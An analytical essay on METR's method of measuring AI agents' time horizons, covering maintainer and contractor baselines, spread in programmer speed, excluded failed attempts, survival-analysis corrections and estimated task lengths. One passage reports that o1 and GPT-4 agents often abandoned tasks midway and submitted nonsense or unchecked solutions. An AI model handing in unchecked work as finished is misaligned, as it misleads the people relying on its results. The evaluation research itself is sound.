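In a later review, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to judge 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers would not have merged many of those that passed the benchmark's tests. Agents in the first experiment may therefore have done worse than maintainers' times predicted partly because their work was marked more strictly. That experiment is only weak evidence that contractors' times are the better predictor.

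Testing this with current agents would require longer issues. A model with a 12-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of about 85% on a 93-minute task and almost 99% on a five-minute one, so METR's short issues would not distinguish well between the two predictions. METR could get longer ones by giving contractors some of the developers' tasks from its developer-productivity trials. The first trial would be the better source, because developers held back some tasks from the second.

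### Time spent understanding code

Software researchers have long studied how much of programmers' time goes to *program comprehension*, or working out what existing code does. Estimates vary, partly because the studies count different activities.

*Source Code Comprehension* (2023) reports the largest of these measurements, from a field study in which 78 professionals at two IT companies in China spent about 58% of their time on comprehension. The researchers also counted work outside the code editor, such as reading in a web browser. *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) notes that senior developers spent a significantly smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones. Seniority usually brings both skill and context, so this difference does not show which of the two reduced the share.

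*Source Code Comprehension* also describes a study that estimated the share at about 70%. The researchers divided developers' activity into understanding, navigating, editing and using the interface, and counted time when the mouse was drifting as understanding. *Code Compass* (2024) puts navigating the codebase alone at about 35%. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) calculated the share for 34 code changes and found a median of 50%, with wide variation between changes. It also notes that hard data on the question were scarce.

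Comprehension takes too small a share of the time on a task to explain the gap between METR's maintainers and contractors. If it takes 58%, someone who could skip all of it would finish 2.4 times as fast. At 70%, they would finish 3.3 times as fast. But the contractor on issue 1 took 81 minutes, 16 times as long as the maintainer, so 76 of those minutes, or 94%, went on work the maintainer did not need to do or did much faster.

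This is probably because professionals mostly work on their own employer's code. The field study measured how much comprehension people still have to do when they already have some context, whereas METR's contractors started with none. Multiplying a contractor's time by 42% would therefore not give a maintainer's time.

Newcomers' estimates are closer to what METR needs. In *GazePrinter* (2026), an experiment on guiding novices through new code, 22 participants estimated how long they would need to understand an unfamiliar codebase. Fourteen said hours and eight said days. Some meant getting a general overview, and others meant understanding the code well enough to change it. Half of the participants did not specify the size of the codebase, though the time depends heavily on it.

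It takes much longer to become productive in a job. Kwa and colleagues write that newly hired junior engineers often need weeks of onboarding before they contribute economic value, and they quote a source that says onboarding "can last from a few weeks to more than a year". This is compatible with a contractor needing about 80 extra minutes for a single issue, because the contractor has to understand only the code that the issue affects. A new employee also has to learn the rest of the system, the organisation's procedures and whom to ask. None of these figures comes from timing newcomers on comparable tasks as they gain experience, which is the evidence METR would need to convert low-context times into high-context ones.

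### Whose time should count

An agent in METR's tests has not worked on the project before, much like the new hire or freelancer METR recommends as the reference. This is the natural comparison for self-contained tasks, because few people have worked on their code and there would often be no maintainer to time.

An employer who wants to know whether an agent can replace an employee needs to compare the agent with a maintainer, because the employee usually is one. It matters little to the employer that a fix the maintainer can make in five minutes would have taken a freelancer 81. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of a high-context professional's daily work.

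The employer also has to count the time someone spends checking the agent's work. Maintainers in METR's experiment took an average of 3.5 minutes to score an agent solution, while contractors took eight. On a five-minute issue, a maintainer who reviews one successful solution saves only a minute and a half. If the agent succeeds half the time and the maintainer reviews attempts until one is good enough, the reviews take seven minutes on average, longer than making the change by hand. The agent would save the maintainer time only if it succeeded on more than 70% of attempts. The threshold for such short issues is probably lower, because reviewers scored easy issues faster than the average. On a four-hour issue, a few minutes of review would hardly matter.

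The meaning of a horizon also depends on whose time is used to measure it. Suppose an agent's horizon is two hours of a newcomer's time. If tasks of that length depended on context as much as METR's own issues did, a newcomer would take 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer, so the maintainer would need only 7 to 24 minutes. If the newcomer instead took a fixed 80 minutes longer, the maintainer would need 40 minutes. The adjustment should be much smaller for most tasks in METR's suites.

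The two conversion methods diverge as horizons grow. A 12-hour horizon becomes between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's time if the slowdown is proportional, but 10 hours 40 minutes if it is a fixed amount of time. We cannot tell from four short issues which is closer for tasks of that length.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that the distinction may matter less once agents' time horizons reach a month of work, or about 167 hours. New hires begin to finish onboarding and produce value at around that point. If onboarding is like any other long task, an agent with that horizon might acquire context as a new employee does and then do high-context work.

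The argument depends on the agent being able to keep what it learns. An employee goes through onboarding once and uses the knowledge for years, but an agent that starts afresh each time would have to repeat it for every task. Employees also learn much of their context from colleagues, and none of the tasks behind the 2025 horizons involved working with other people. A month-long horizon on those tasks would not by itself show that an agent could learn a job as an employee does.

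## How much skilled people differ in speed

METR's baseliners all start a task without knowing its code, but their times for the same task still differ widely. In March 2026 METR measured the spread on tasks that more than one person had completed, and found that the natural logarithms of the times had a standard deviation of about 0.78. If a task typically takes two hours, 80% of successful attempts should take between 44 minutes and 5 hours 26 minutes. This is a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, which METR gives as roughly three.

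### How METR measured the spread

METR assumed that each successful time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. It also assumed that these factors are independent and follow the same log-normal distribution for every task. In logarithms:

log T = log t + e

Here T is one person's time, t is the true length of the task, and e is a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Nobody knows t, so METR used the geometric mean of the successful times instead.

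The three baseliners in the earlier example needed 1, 2 and 4 hours. The geometric mean of their times is 2 hours, and the natural logarithms of the times differ from the logarithm of that mean by −0.69, 0 and 0.69. The squares of these differences add up to 0.96. Dividing by two, one fewer than the number of people, gives a variance of 0.48 and a σ of 0.69. METR's baseliners therefore differ slightly more than these three.

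We divide by two because the geometric mean of three times is closer to those times, on average, than the true length is. Dividing by three would give a σ of only 0.57. METR does not report whether it made this correction. If it did not, and most tasks had about three successes, the real σ would be nearer 0.96.

METR found that the model fitted reasonably well and saw no clear sign that the spread was wider for some tasks than for others. But METR has timed few long tasks, so it had little data for checking this on them. The estimate also predates the TH2 results that Kinniment and colleagues published in November.

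ErnestScribbler appears to have found a similar spread in a reanalysis. An error in task lengths as large as the spread between people changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83.

### How much averaging helps

If n people complete a task independently, the standard error of their geometric mean time is σ/√n on the logarithmic scale, where σ is the standard deviation of log completion times. Timing four people instead of one therefore halves the standard error.

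| Successful baselines | Standard error (log scale) | 80% range, as a factor | 80% range for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.7 | 44 min to 5 h 26 min |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 59 min to 4 h 3 min |
| 4 | 0.39 | 1.65 | 1 h 13 min to 3 h 18 min |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 1 h 27 min to 2 h 45 min |

METR usually has about four successes per task. With four, one measured length in five is still wrong by a factor of more than 1.65, so a two-hour task could easily be listed in the suite as taking 75 minutes or three hours.

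Estimating 80% of task lengths to within a factor of 1.25 would take about 20 successful attempts per task, and estimating them to within a factor of 1.1 would take about 110. Kwa and colleagues had only 286 successful attempts in total for all their tasks longer than a minute.

### Ordinary and geometric means

The spread also determines how much the choice of average matters. For log-normal times, the ordinary mean of n attempts exceeds their geometric mean by an average factor of

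exp(σ²(1 − 1/n)/2)

With σ = 0.78 and four successes, this is exp(0.228), or 1.26, so the ordinary mean would be 26% higher. With three successes it would be 22% higher. METR's note on limitations reports a similar increase in its own data, about 25%. This suggests that METR's baselines do not contain many more very slow attempts than a log-normal distribution predicts.

The gap widens as more people attempt a task, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very slow. It approaches 36% for a very large group and is zero when only one attempt succeeds. If METR switched to the ordinary mean, the recorded lengths of its best-measured tasks would therefore increase most, while lengths based on a single baseline or an estimate would not change.

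A company that pays freelancers by the hour for many such tasks should still budget with the ordinary mean, because the company also pays for the slow attempts.

### Sixty years of comparing programmers

The best-known measurement of differences between programmers comes from a 1966 experiment, which Sackman, Erikson and Grant described in a 1968 paper. It tested whether programmers worked faster at an interactive terminal or by submitting a program and waiting two hours for the result. Twelve professionals took part, with an average of seven years' experience according to Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*. Each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic expressions and one to find the way through a maze. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

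The ratio became famous as a measure of how much programmers differ, but the slowest and fastest programmers had worked under very different conditions. In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey pointed out that the slowest had used machine language and waited two hours for each result, while the fastest had used a high-level language at a terminal. Some participants also had much more experience with the system than others. After allowing for these differences, Dickey attributed a ratio of only about 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves.

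*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) reanalysed the same data. Comparing only people who had worked in the same way reduced the ratio to 14 to 1, and leaving out those who had used assembly language reduced it to 9.5 to 1. The remaining disagreement with Dickey is unsurprising because each group had only six people, and Prechelt's plots show that the high ratios usually came from one very slow person.

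A more basic problem with the ratio of slowest to fastest is that it depends on the number of people. Adding someone to a group can raise the ratio but not lower it. Jørgensen calculates in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* that if σ is 0.5, the expected ratio is about 4 to 1 among five people and 9 to 1 among thirty. With METR's σ of 0.78, it would typically be about 6 to 1 among five people and 24 to 1 among thirty. Around 40 of METR's baseliners would be enough to produce the famous 28 to 1, even if they all used the same language and equipment.

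Prechelt therefore prefers to divide a group into a slower and a faster half and compare their median times. He collected data from 61 experiments, or parts of experiments, with 614 participants. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, although the difference was often larger when people wrote programs from scratch.

This conflicts less than it seems to with McConnell's *What Does 10x Mean?*, which describes tenfold differences between equally experienced programmers as one of the most replicated results in software engineering research. If σ is 0.5, the slower half of a group takes twice as long as the faster half, but the slowest of thirty people takes about nine times as long as the fastest. The tenfold figure is misleading only as a comparison of typical programmers.

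*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) illustrates this with a later experiment by Prechelt. Participants who used Java took between 3.8 and 63 hours on the same task. The slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest, but the 75th percentile time was only 2.55 times the 25th.

For log-normal times, each value of σ corresponds to one ratio between the slower and faster halves. This makes it possible to put METR's figure beside the others:

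| Source | People timed | Slower half ÷ faster half | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | METR's baseliners | 2.9 | 0.78 |
| *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* | Java users in Prechelt's later experiment | 2.55 | 0.69 |
| Jørgensen | 494 people on a course, ten exercises in C | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Prechelt | Typical group in the 61 experiments, mostly students | 2 | 0.51 |
| Prechelt | 166 professionals in a 1984 study by DeMarco and Lister | 1.9 | 0.48 |
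| Jørgensen | 20 professionals, five changes to a Java system | 1.8 | 0.45 |

METR's baseliners vary more in speed than any of the other groups. Jørgensen also reports the ratio of 90th to 10th percentile productivity for each of 21 programming tasks, and the highest was 6.45. METR's σ implies a ratio of 7.4.

In Jørgensen's data, the spread tended to be wider for complex tasks and narrower among developers whom researchers had selected for skill, which may partly explain the difference. METR's tasks cover several fields and were not always closely matched to people's expertise, whereas the 20 Java professionals were all doing the kind of work that researchers had hired them to do.

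Different rules for what counts as finished may also contribute. Prechelt warns that in most of his 61 experiments some participants saved time by handing in poorer work. METR counts a time only if the solution reaches the required score, so a struggling participant has to keep going or fail.

Professionals seem to expect less variation than METR found. Jørgensen asked 74 of them to imagine seven developers, all with at least a year's experience of an application, separately completing the same task. On average, they thought the most productive would be 4.27 times as productive as the least. METR's σ implies a typical ratio of about 8 among seven people. The survey recorded only impressions, but developers who know an application may really vary less than METR's newcomers.

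### Skill, the right trick and luck

One baseliner may finish a task faster than another for at least three reasons. They may be faster at most tasks. They may know the trick this task needs, perhaps because they fixed a similar bug last month. Or they may be lucky and look for the fault in the right file first.

Researchers can separate general speed from the other two by having the same people do several of the same tasks. Jørgensen had such data for the 20 Java professionals and the 494 people on the C course. He fitted a mixed model, which estimates how long each task generally takes and how fast each person generally is, then measures the remaining variation. Stable differences between people accounted for 64% of the variance in one group and 63% in the other.

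If the share were the same for METR's baseliners, stable differences would have a σ of about 0.62 and the remaining variation a σ of about 0.47. Someone one standard deviation faster than average would consistently need 54% of the average time.

Jørgensen treats the remaining variance as random, but some of it comes from knowing the right trick. Someone who knows the trick, unlike someone who got lucky, would be quick again if they could attempt the task afresh. A person who repeats a task remembers the solution, whereas evaluators can run an agent on the same task eight times with no memory of earlier attempts.

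Evaluators could address this by giving people close variants of a task in random order, although what people learned from one variant would still help with the next. They could also ask baseliners beforehand which methods they know, or have reviewers watch the recordings and note who recognised the problem immediately.

METR's existing baselines are poorly suited to measuring how much people differ in speed. People made only about four attempts each, and many of these failed, so a typical baseliner probably contributed two or three usable times. Someone who was quick on two tasks may be a fast programmer or may have been lucky both times, and only a few other people completed the same tasks for comparison. With a record of who made each attempt, METR could roughly estimate how much of the variance in times comes from stable differences between people, but it could not reliably identify which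 individuals were fast.

A better experiment would be affordable. Having 20 people each do the same ten two-hour tasks would take about 400 hours of work. At HCAST's base pay of $50 to $100 an hour, this would cost $20,000 to $40,000 before bonuses, a fraction of what METR has already spent on baselining.

It matters whether differences in speed between people are due to luck or are consistent, because luck tends to cancel out across many attempts and tasks. A consistent difference does not cancel out when the same fast person supplies the times for several tasks, especially if those tasks are all long.

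### Typical professionals or top engineers

METR describes task length as "human expert completion time", while Nguyen and Fithian describe it as the time a professional software engineer needs. The expert and the professional engineer could be quite different people. In practice, METR's task lengths reflect the time taken by a typical successful baseliner, meaning a person who completed the task when timed for the human baseline.

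Jørgensen's results allow a rough estimate of how much faster a top engineer would be. If 64% of the variance comes from stable differences between people, someone at the 90th percentile of speed in METR's pool would typically need 54 minutes for a two-hour task. The fastest tenth of individual attempts would take less than 44 minutes, partly because some people would get lucky or happen to know the trick. The best engineers at an AI company may be faster than almost anyone in the pool, so they may need less than 54 minutes.

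An AI company that wants to know whether agents can do its own engineers' work should use those engineers' times. For METR's comparison with freelancers, the typical professional's time is more suitable. It is also more practical than the fastest recorded time, which depends on how many people try. For a task with a typical time of two hours, the fastest of three people would usually take about 62 minutes, and the fastest of ten about 36.

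METR could instead time some top engineers on a sample of its tasks and publish a conversion factor. The sample would need to include tasks of different lengths, since Witkin may be right that specialists save proportionally more time on long tasks.

It would also need to choose those engineers by testing them. Jørgensen found that more experienced people were, if anything, slightly slower. The correlation between experience and productivity was −0.22 among the Java professionals and −0.27 on the C course. Only the C course result was statistically significant, but he cites several other studies that also found little or no relationship. The experience of METR's baseliners is therefore a poor guide to their speed.

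### When stronger people do the harder tasks

Errors in individual task lengths matter less if they are unrelated to how long the tasks are. They would be related if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, or if those people chose them, a possibility ErnestScribbler raised. METR's March note says some tasks have no baselines because nobody was asked to do them or chose to, so the baseliners seem to have had some choice. Strong programmers also had a financial reason to choose long tasks, since the bonuses grew with the average time, while weaker ones risked spending hours on an attempt that earned no bonus.

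Suppose average baseliners do the ten-minute tasks and people one standard deviation faster do the eight-hour tasks. With a σ of 0.62 for stable differences between people, the eight-hour tasks would appear to take about 4.3 hours, while the ten-minute tasks would have the right length. The strongest agents' horizons would be too short relative to those of weaker agents, so progress would look slower than it was. Timing more people who are just as fast would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

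The bias might also go in the other direction. If METR had trouble finding specialists for its longest tasks and gave those tasks to people with loosely related experience, the measured times would be too long.

Randomly assigning people to tasks would remove the bias from who attempts each one, but timing only those who succeed would still bias the results. In another of Jørgensen's data sets, 100 professionals attempted five short Java tasks, and 15 produced an acceptable solution to the hardest. Among those 15, productivity at the 90th percentile was 1.26 times that at the 10th, compared with about 2.7 times for each of the other tasks. Jørgensen links the narrow spread to the absence of less skilled people. A task length based on those 15 would describe a more skilled group than the original 100.

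A mixed model could correct for differences between baseliners, but only if enough of them had done both short and long tasks. If strong baseliners did only long tasks and everyone else did only short ones, the model could not separate the difficulty of the tasks from the speed of the people doing them. METR could prevent this by giving all its baseliners at least one task in common. It already pays applicants to do a sample task, and if it gave them all the same one, their times would give a first comparison of their speed.

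## Failed, abandoned and time-capped attempts

Kwa and colleagues report 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which only 286 (51%) succeeded. On longer tasks, the success rate was often below half. METR excludes unsuccessful attempts when it calculates task lengths, even if the person worked for hours before stopping.

METR ignores people who failed when it averages task times. This has little effect if they failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if they failed because they were slow, the average comes from the quicker people and makes the task look shorter than it is.

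### How attempts fail

Some baseliners submit an answer they believe is right, but the scoring program rejects it. Some give up. Others may still be working after eight hours, the most METR paid for per task. METR had checked that every task was possible, but an attempt could still fail because the baseliner lacked expertise or because of a problem outside their control, such as an unclear instruction or a crashed machine.

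These failures provide different evidence about how long the task takes:

| What went wrong | What we learn from the recorded time | Do agents fail this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | How long the person took to reach that answer | Yes |
| Gave up | This person needed longer, if they could do the task at all | Yes |
| Ran out of time | This person needed longer | Yes, if they reach a usage limit |
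| Lacked expertise | Little about how long a qualified person needs | Sometimes |
| Faulty task or equipment | Nothing | Yes, if the fault affects their runs too |

Kwa and colleagues describe the human failures only in general terms. They write that a substantial fraction involved people who lacked the expertise or who gave up for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or an interruption.

They classified agents' failures in more detail, reading 32 failed runs by o1 and 31 by a version of GPT-4. In half of o1's failures and a quarter of GPT-4's, the agent abandoned the task midway and submitted nonsense or a solution it had not checked.

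### Why METR leaves failures out

Kwa and colleagues would have liked to know how the chance of success on each task rises with the time a person spends, but the many extra attempts this required would have cost too much. They also object in principle to counting failures whose causes do not apply to AI models, such as boredom or leaving for a better-paid task. METR's baseliners often had a better-paid task to move on to, because METR paid bonuses only for success. This made it worthwhile to guess or quit when a task was going badly.

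Excluding people who left to earn more elsewhere makes sense. The case for excluding the other failures is weaker, because agents also submit wrong answers and abandon tasks, and METR counts those runs against them. For example, METR drops the attempt if a person misreads the instructions and submits the wrong file, but the same mistake by an agent lowers the agent's horizon.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successful attempts underestimates task lengths, most of all for long tasks. They add that METR may therefore be underestimating both what models can do and how fast they are improving. METR's January 2026 note on limitations likewise says that treating failures as evidence of longer tasks would increase the measured lengths.

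We can estimate the size of the bias in a simple case. Suppose everyone works until they succeed or reach a strict eight-hour limit, and that log completion times have the spread METR measured, σ = 0.78. The geometric mean of the successful times is then:

| Typical time without a limit | Share who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of successful times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 96% | 1.9 h |
| 4 h | 81% | 3.1 h |
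| 8 h | 50% | 4.3 h |
| 16 h | 19% | 5.2 h |

The limit hardly affects the two-hour task, but it makes the 16-hour task appear to take a third of its real length. It also makes long tasks look too similar. A 16-hour task appears to take only 1.7 times as long as a four-hour one, instead of four times. If an agent's true horizon doubled twice, from 4 to 16 hours, its measured horizon would less than double.

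This bias doesn't affect most of METR's longest tasks, because their lengths are estimates. The five exceptions in METR's TH1.1 suite may be its RE-Bench tasks, which all have a fixed length of eight hours.

### Using the time of an unfinished attempt

Medical researchers often face the same problem. In a study of how long patients survive, some patients are still alive when researchers last hear from them. Their survival times are *right-censored*, meaning that researchers know only a minimum for each one.

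*Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026) shows two ways of handling this, using data on 299 patients. To predict whether a patient would die within 180 days, the researchers had to leave out patients whose follow-up ended earlier, because nobody knew whether they had lived that long, and counting them as survivors would have assumed that they had. In the survival analysis, they kept all 299 patients and, for those with no recorded death, used the time up to the last follow-up.

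For a timed task, the event is success instead of death. If a baseliner stops after four hours, we know that they would have needed more than four hours. The calculation has four steps:

1. Assume a distribution for completion times. Here it is log-normal with a typical time of e^μ and a known spread σ.
2. For each success, calculate the probability density at the recorded time, which measures how well that time fits a given μ.
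3. For each stopped attempt, calculate the probability of needing longer than the recorded time.
4. Multiply these values together and find the μ that makes the product largest.

The product is called the likelihood:

L(μ) = ∏ f(tᵢ) × ∏ S(cⱼ)

The tᵢ are the times of the successes and the cⱼ are the times at which the other people stopped. For log-normal times,

f(t) = φ((ln t − μ)/σ) / (σt)

S(c) = 1 − Φ((ln c − μ)/σ)

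where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x.

Suppose two people complete a task in 2 and 3 hours, and two others stop without success after 4 and 6 hours. METR would use only the successes, whose geometric mean is 2.4 hours. But if 2.4 hours were the typical time, it would be surprising for two of the four people to work for at least four hours without finishing. The next table compares four possible typical times, with σ fixed at 0.78. The second column shows how well each time fits the two successes, where 1 is the best possible fit.

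| Typical time | Fit to the successes | Chance of needing over 4 h | Chance of needing over 6 h | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 h | 1.00 | 26% | 13% | 0.03 |
| 3.5 h | 0.81 | 43% | 24% | 0.09 |
| 4.7 h | 0.50 | 58% | 38% | 0.11 |
| 8 h | 0.10 | 81% | 64% | 0.05 |

The product is largest at about 4.7 hours, nearly twice METR's figure. At that value, the geometric mean time is about 7.9 hours for people who need more than 4 hours, and about 10.3 hours for people who need more than 6. In effect, the method fills in the missing times with these estimates and then takes the usual geometric mean of all four people's times (2, 3, 7.9 and 10.3 hours), which is 4.7 hours.

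This estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% range of roughly 2.7 to 8.2 hours. Estimating σ from the same four attempts, instead of fixing it, gives a σ of about 0.70 and a typical time of 4.5 hours. The similar result is reassuring, but four attempts are too few to estimate σ reliably.

The example also suggests that METR's practical objection is weaker than it seems. Four attempts are too few to show the full shape of one task's success curve. If all tasks have the same spread, though, as METR assumed when it estimated σ, only each task's typical time still has to be estimated. But leaving out the failures may have made that σ too small, because the slowest people are the most likely to be missing.

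When nobody succeeds, the method gives only a lower bound. If three people all stop after eight hours, a longer typical time always fits better, so no single value is best. But if the typical time were below about 7.5 hours, the chance of all three needing more than eight would be less than 10%. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of TH1.1's tasks as having no valid human time, in some cases because too few people succeeded.

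The effect is smaller across the whole suite than in the worked example. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### When people stop because they are stuck

The method assumes that someone who stops after four hours would have needed about as much additional time as others still working at that point. This is reasonable if they stopped for a dentist's appointment or because a limit applied to everyone, but wrong if they stopped because they realised they could not do the task.

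Statisticians call this *informative censoring* because the stopping time is related to the unobserved completion time. *From Multi-site Kaplan-Meier Curves to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) gives a medical analogy in which follow-up ends when patients receive a treatment for reasons related to their prognosis. The remaining patients are then no longer typical of the original group.

Suppose a fifth baseliner opens the task from the example, sees that it requires graphics-card programming they have never done, and leaves after ten minutes. Almost anyone would need more than ten minutes for a task of several hours, so this attempt barely affects the estimate, which stays at 4.7 hours. If the same person instead struggles for eight hours before stopping, the estimate rises to 6.1 hours, even though their ability is the same.

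METR's pay scheme encouraged baseliners to quit early, for example after ten minutes. If many of those who quit would have been slow, a survival analysis of METR's data would still underestimate task lengths. It could instead overestimate them if the strongest baseliners were the ones who quit, since they had the most to gain from moving to another task. The method would treat their short censored times as those of average people.

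It is also unclear whether to count the person without graphics experience. METR wants the time of someone with relevant expertise, so it may be best to exclude them, as METR does. Someone has to decide this before running the calculation, preferably based on the person's background and not on their failure.

Wrong answers need different treatment from stopped attempts. A baseliner who submits a wrong answer after an hour believes they have finished. They would not have continued to the right answer without being told of the mistake, so describing them as partway through a longer successful attempt is misleading.

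Suppose half of the people attempting a task fall into a trap, and everyone submits an answer after one hour, so half the answers are wrong. METR's rule gives a length of one hour. Treating the wrong answers as censored at one hour gives about an hour and a half, but nobody needed that long and more time would not have helped. The task is hard because people have to notice the trap, and evaluators would describe this better by reporting both a one-hour completion time and a 50% success rate.

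METR could separate these cases by recording why each attempt ended. It could also ask people who stop how much they had left to do and whether they thought they could have finished. Their answers would be rough, but would help distinguish someone who was nearly done from someone who had no idea how to proceed. METR has screen recordings of the HCAST attempts, so reviewers could classify many of the old failures too.

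### Setting the time in advance

RE-Bench's fixed eight-hour limit avoids most of these problems. A person who makes little progress gets a low score, so nobody has to guess when they would have finished.

However, the passing score for agents reintroduces a little of the selection, because it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If those who gave up earlier were doing badly, the passing score is higher than the full group would have averaged, and agents' horizons are underestimated.

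Evaluators could also use fixed time limits to measure a task's length, if the task has a clear pass mark. Suppose 20 people each have four hours and nine (45%) succeed. If times are log-normal with a σ of 0.78, half of people would succeed within about 4.4 hours. The calculation needs only the number of successes, so it does not matter whether the other 11 people gave up, ran out of time or gave a wrong answer.

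People would still have to try for the full four hours, so METR would need to pay them in a way that did not reward leaving early. By giving different groups limits of one, two, four and eight hours, METR could trace the whole success curve without assuming a log-normal distribution. For a task with a trap, the curve might level off at 50% or below, which would show that more time did not help the remaining people succeed.

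With twenty people working for up to four hours each, this method would take up to 80 hours per task. At that rate, the 2,529 hours of baselines behind the 2025 paper would cover about 32 tasks. METR could reserve the method for a small sample of long tasks and use the results to check its other task lengths.

### The human time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a curve of success against task length to the human baseliners' attempts, as they do for agents. This gave a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, because they paid people for up to eight hours per task and thought a person given x hours should have a horizon of x hours.

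Kwa and colleagues warn against comparing the human and AI horizons directly. They think the human one is artificially low because many people failed only as a result of the incentives. If it were taken literally, o3's 110-minute horizon in the same paper would already exceed a skilled professional's, and Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would be eight times as long as the professional's.

Counting only successful times is probably another reason the measured human horizon is below eight hours. In the earlier calculation with a strict eight-hour limit, half of people completed the task that typically took eight hours, but its length under METR's rule was 4.3 hours. The measured horizon should therefore be about 4.3 hours, not eight, even if everyone tried as hard as they could and made no mistakes.

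Something else must account for the rest of the gap, from 4.3 hours to 1.5. Early quitting probably explains part of it, as Kwa and colleagues say. But some baseliners presumably made mistakes or lacked the skills for the task, and those would be real failures. Without a count of failures by cause, we cannot tell how much of the gap would remain under better incentives.

### Comparing agents with human success rates

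*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human success curve despite its flaws. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so its author argues that a 50% success rate at every length is the wrong test of whether AI has reached human level. METR's fitted curve gives baseliners a 22% chance of success at 16 hours, and the author puts it at about 3% for month-long tasks. (The 3% corresponds to a month of 720 hours. For a working month of 167 hours, the same curve gives about 7%.)

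The author therefore defines a *human-relative horizon* as the task length up to which an AI succeeds more often than METR's baseliners. It is the point where their two success curves cross:

log t* = (β log h − β_H log h_H) / (β − β_H)

Here h and β are the agent's 50% horizon and slope, and h_H and β_H are those of the baseliners. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the baseliners, but its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, where both succeed about 36% of the time. GPT-5 does better on tasks shorter than that, and the baseliners do better on longer ones.

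By this measure, the horizon of leading models doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The author does not expect steady exponential growth, because as a model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves towards infinity. A hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date, fitted the data much better than an exponential did. It implied that AI would exceed METR's baseliners at every task length by September 2026. The author left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the fit and cautions that the comparison depends heavily on which models are included.

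The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how unstable the measure is. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for the baseliners. Because these slopes are almost equal, the human-relative horizon is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If the slope for Opus 4.5 were 0.42, with the same 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the human-relative horizon would be about 16 years. METR's data are not precise enough to distinguish slopes this close together.

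Better human results would change the estimated horizon even more. If people's chance of success at 16 hours were 50% instead of 22%, the author calculates that the horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR thinks its baseliners' incentives are poor enough to make such an improvement plausible. The date when the hyperbola becomes infinite would move much less, to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people succeeded 80% of the time at 16 hours. But these dates depend on extending the human curve far beyond the tasks people attempted.

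There is little basis for that extrapolation. The human curve falls slowly, possibly because people who get through the first few hours of a task become less and less likely to fail. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve this shallow could also occur if each task has a constant risk of failure per minute, as long as some tasks are riskier than others. For baseliners, the riskier tasks might be those outside their expertise. Under further assumptions, repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations for agents, but people remember what they learned the first time.

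The human-relative horizon also uses METR's existing task lengths, so it does not correct the bias from counting only successes, as its author acknowledges. But the author is right that a 50% threshold has no special connection to human performance. Evaluators could address this by reporting human and AI success rates side by side at particular lengths. On the same fitted curves, Opus 4.5 succeeds on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks, compared with about 57% and 22% for METR's baseliners. The model leads at both lengths, but its 16-hour lead would disappear if better-paid people succeeded on a third of those tasks.

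## Task lengths set by estimate

METR estimates a task's length by judgement if nobody completes it under timed conditions, because there are no successful times to average. Kwa and colleagues did this for 21 of their 169 tasks (12%). In TH1.1 the share rose to 29% of 228 tasks, or about 66, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The longer TH2 tasks also have estimated lengths.

### Where measured times are missing

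METR timed people on all 66 SWAA tasks, so the estimates all fall on tasks of about a minute or more. About 41% of those tasks in TH1.1 have estimated lengths. Among the longest tasks the share is twice as high, as the counts METR published with TH1.1 show:

| Task length | Estimated in the 2025 suite | Estimated in TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | about 13 of 155 (8%) | about 40 of 197 (20%) |
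| 8 hours or more | 8 of 14 (57%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but none of the added tasks had a baseline, and the number of long tasks with baselines fell from six to five.

Some of the 26 tasks in the bottom row may not belong there, since a task that would take people three hours goes in that row if someone estimates it at nine.

The five baselined tasks may be the RE-Bench problems, whose length METR fixed at eight hours. TH1.1 contains five RE-Bench tasks, and the appendix to the 2025 paper gives six (the main text gives seven). These numbers match METR's counts of long baselined tasks in both suites. If these are the same tasks, METR did not get any of the lengths of eight hours or more by timing people until they succeeded.

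A task can lack a usable human completion time because nobody attempted it, everyone who tried it failed, or, as Nguyen and Fithian note, too few people succeeded. All three are more likely for long tasks, because METR limited pay to eight hours and people often fail long tasks.

Whether people failed a task or never tried it matters for its estimate. A task that nobody tried may be quite ordinary, but one that three people failed is probably harder than its designer expected. METR has not published how many of its estimated tasks fall into each group.

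### How METR makes an estimate

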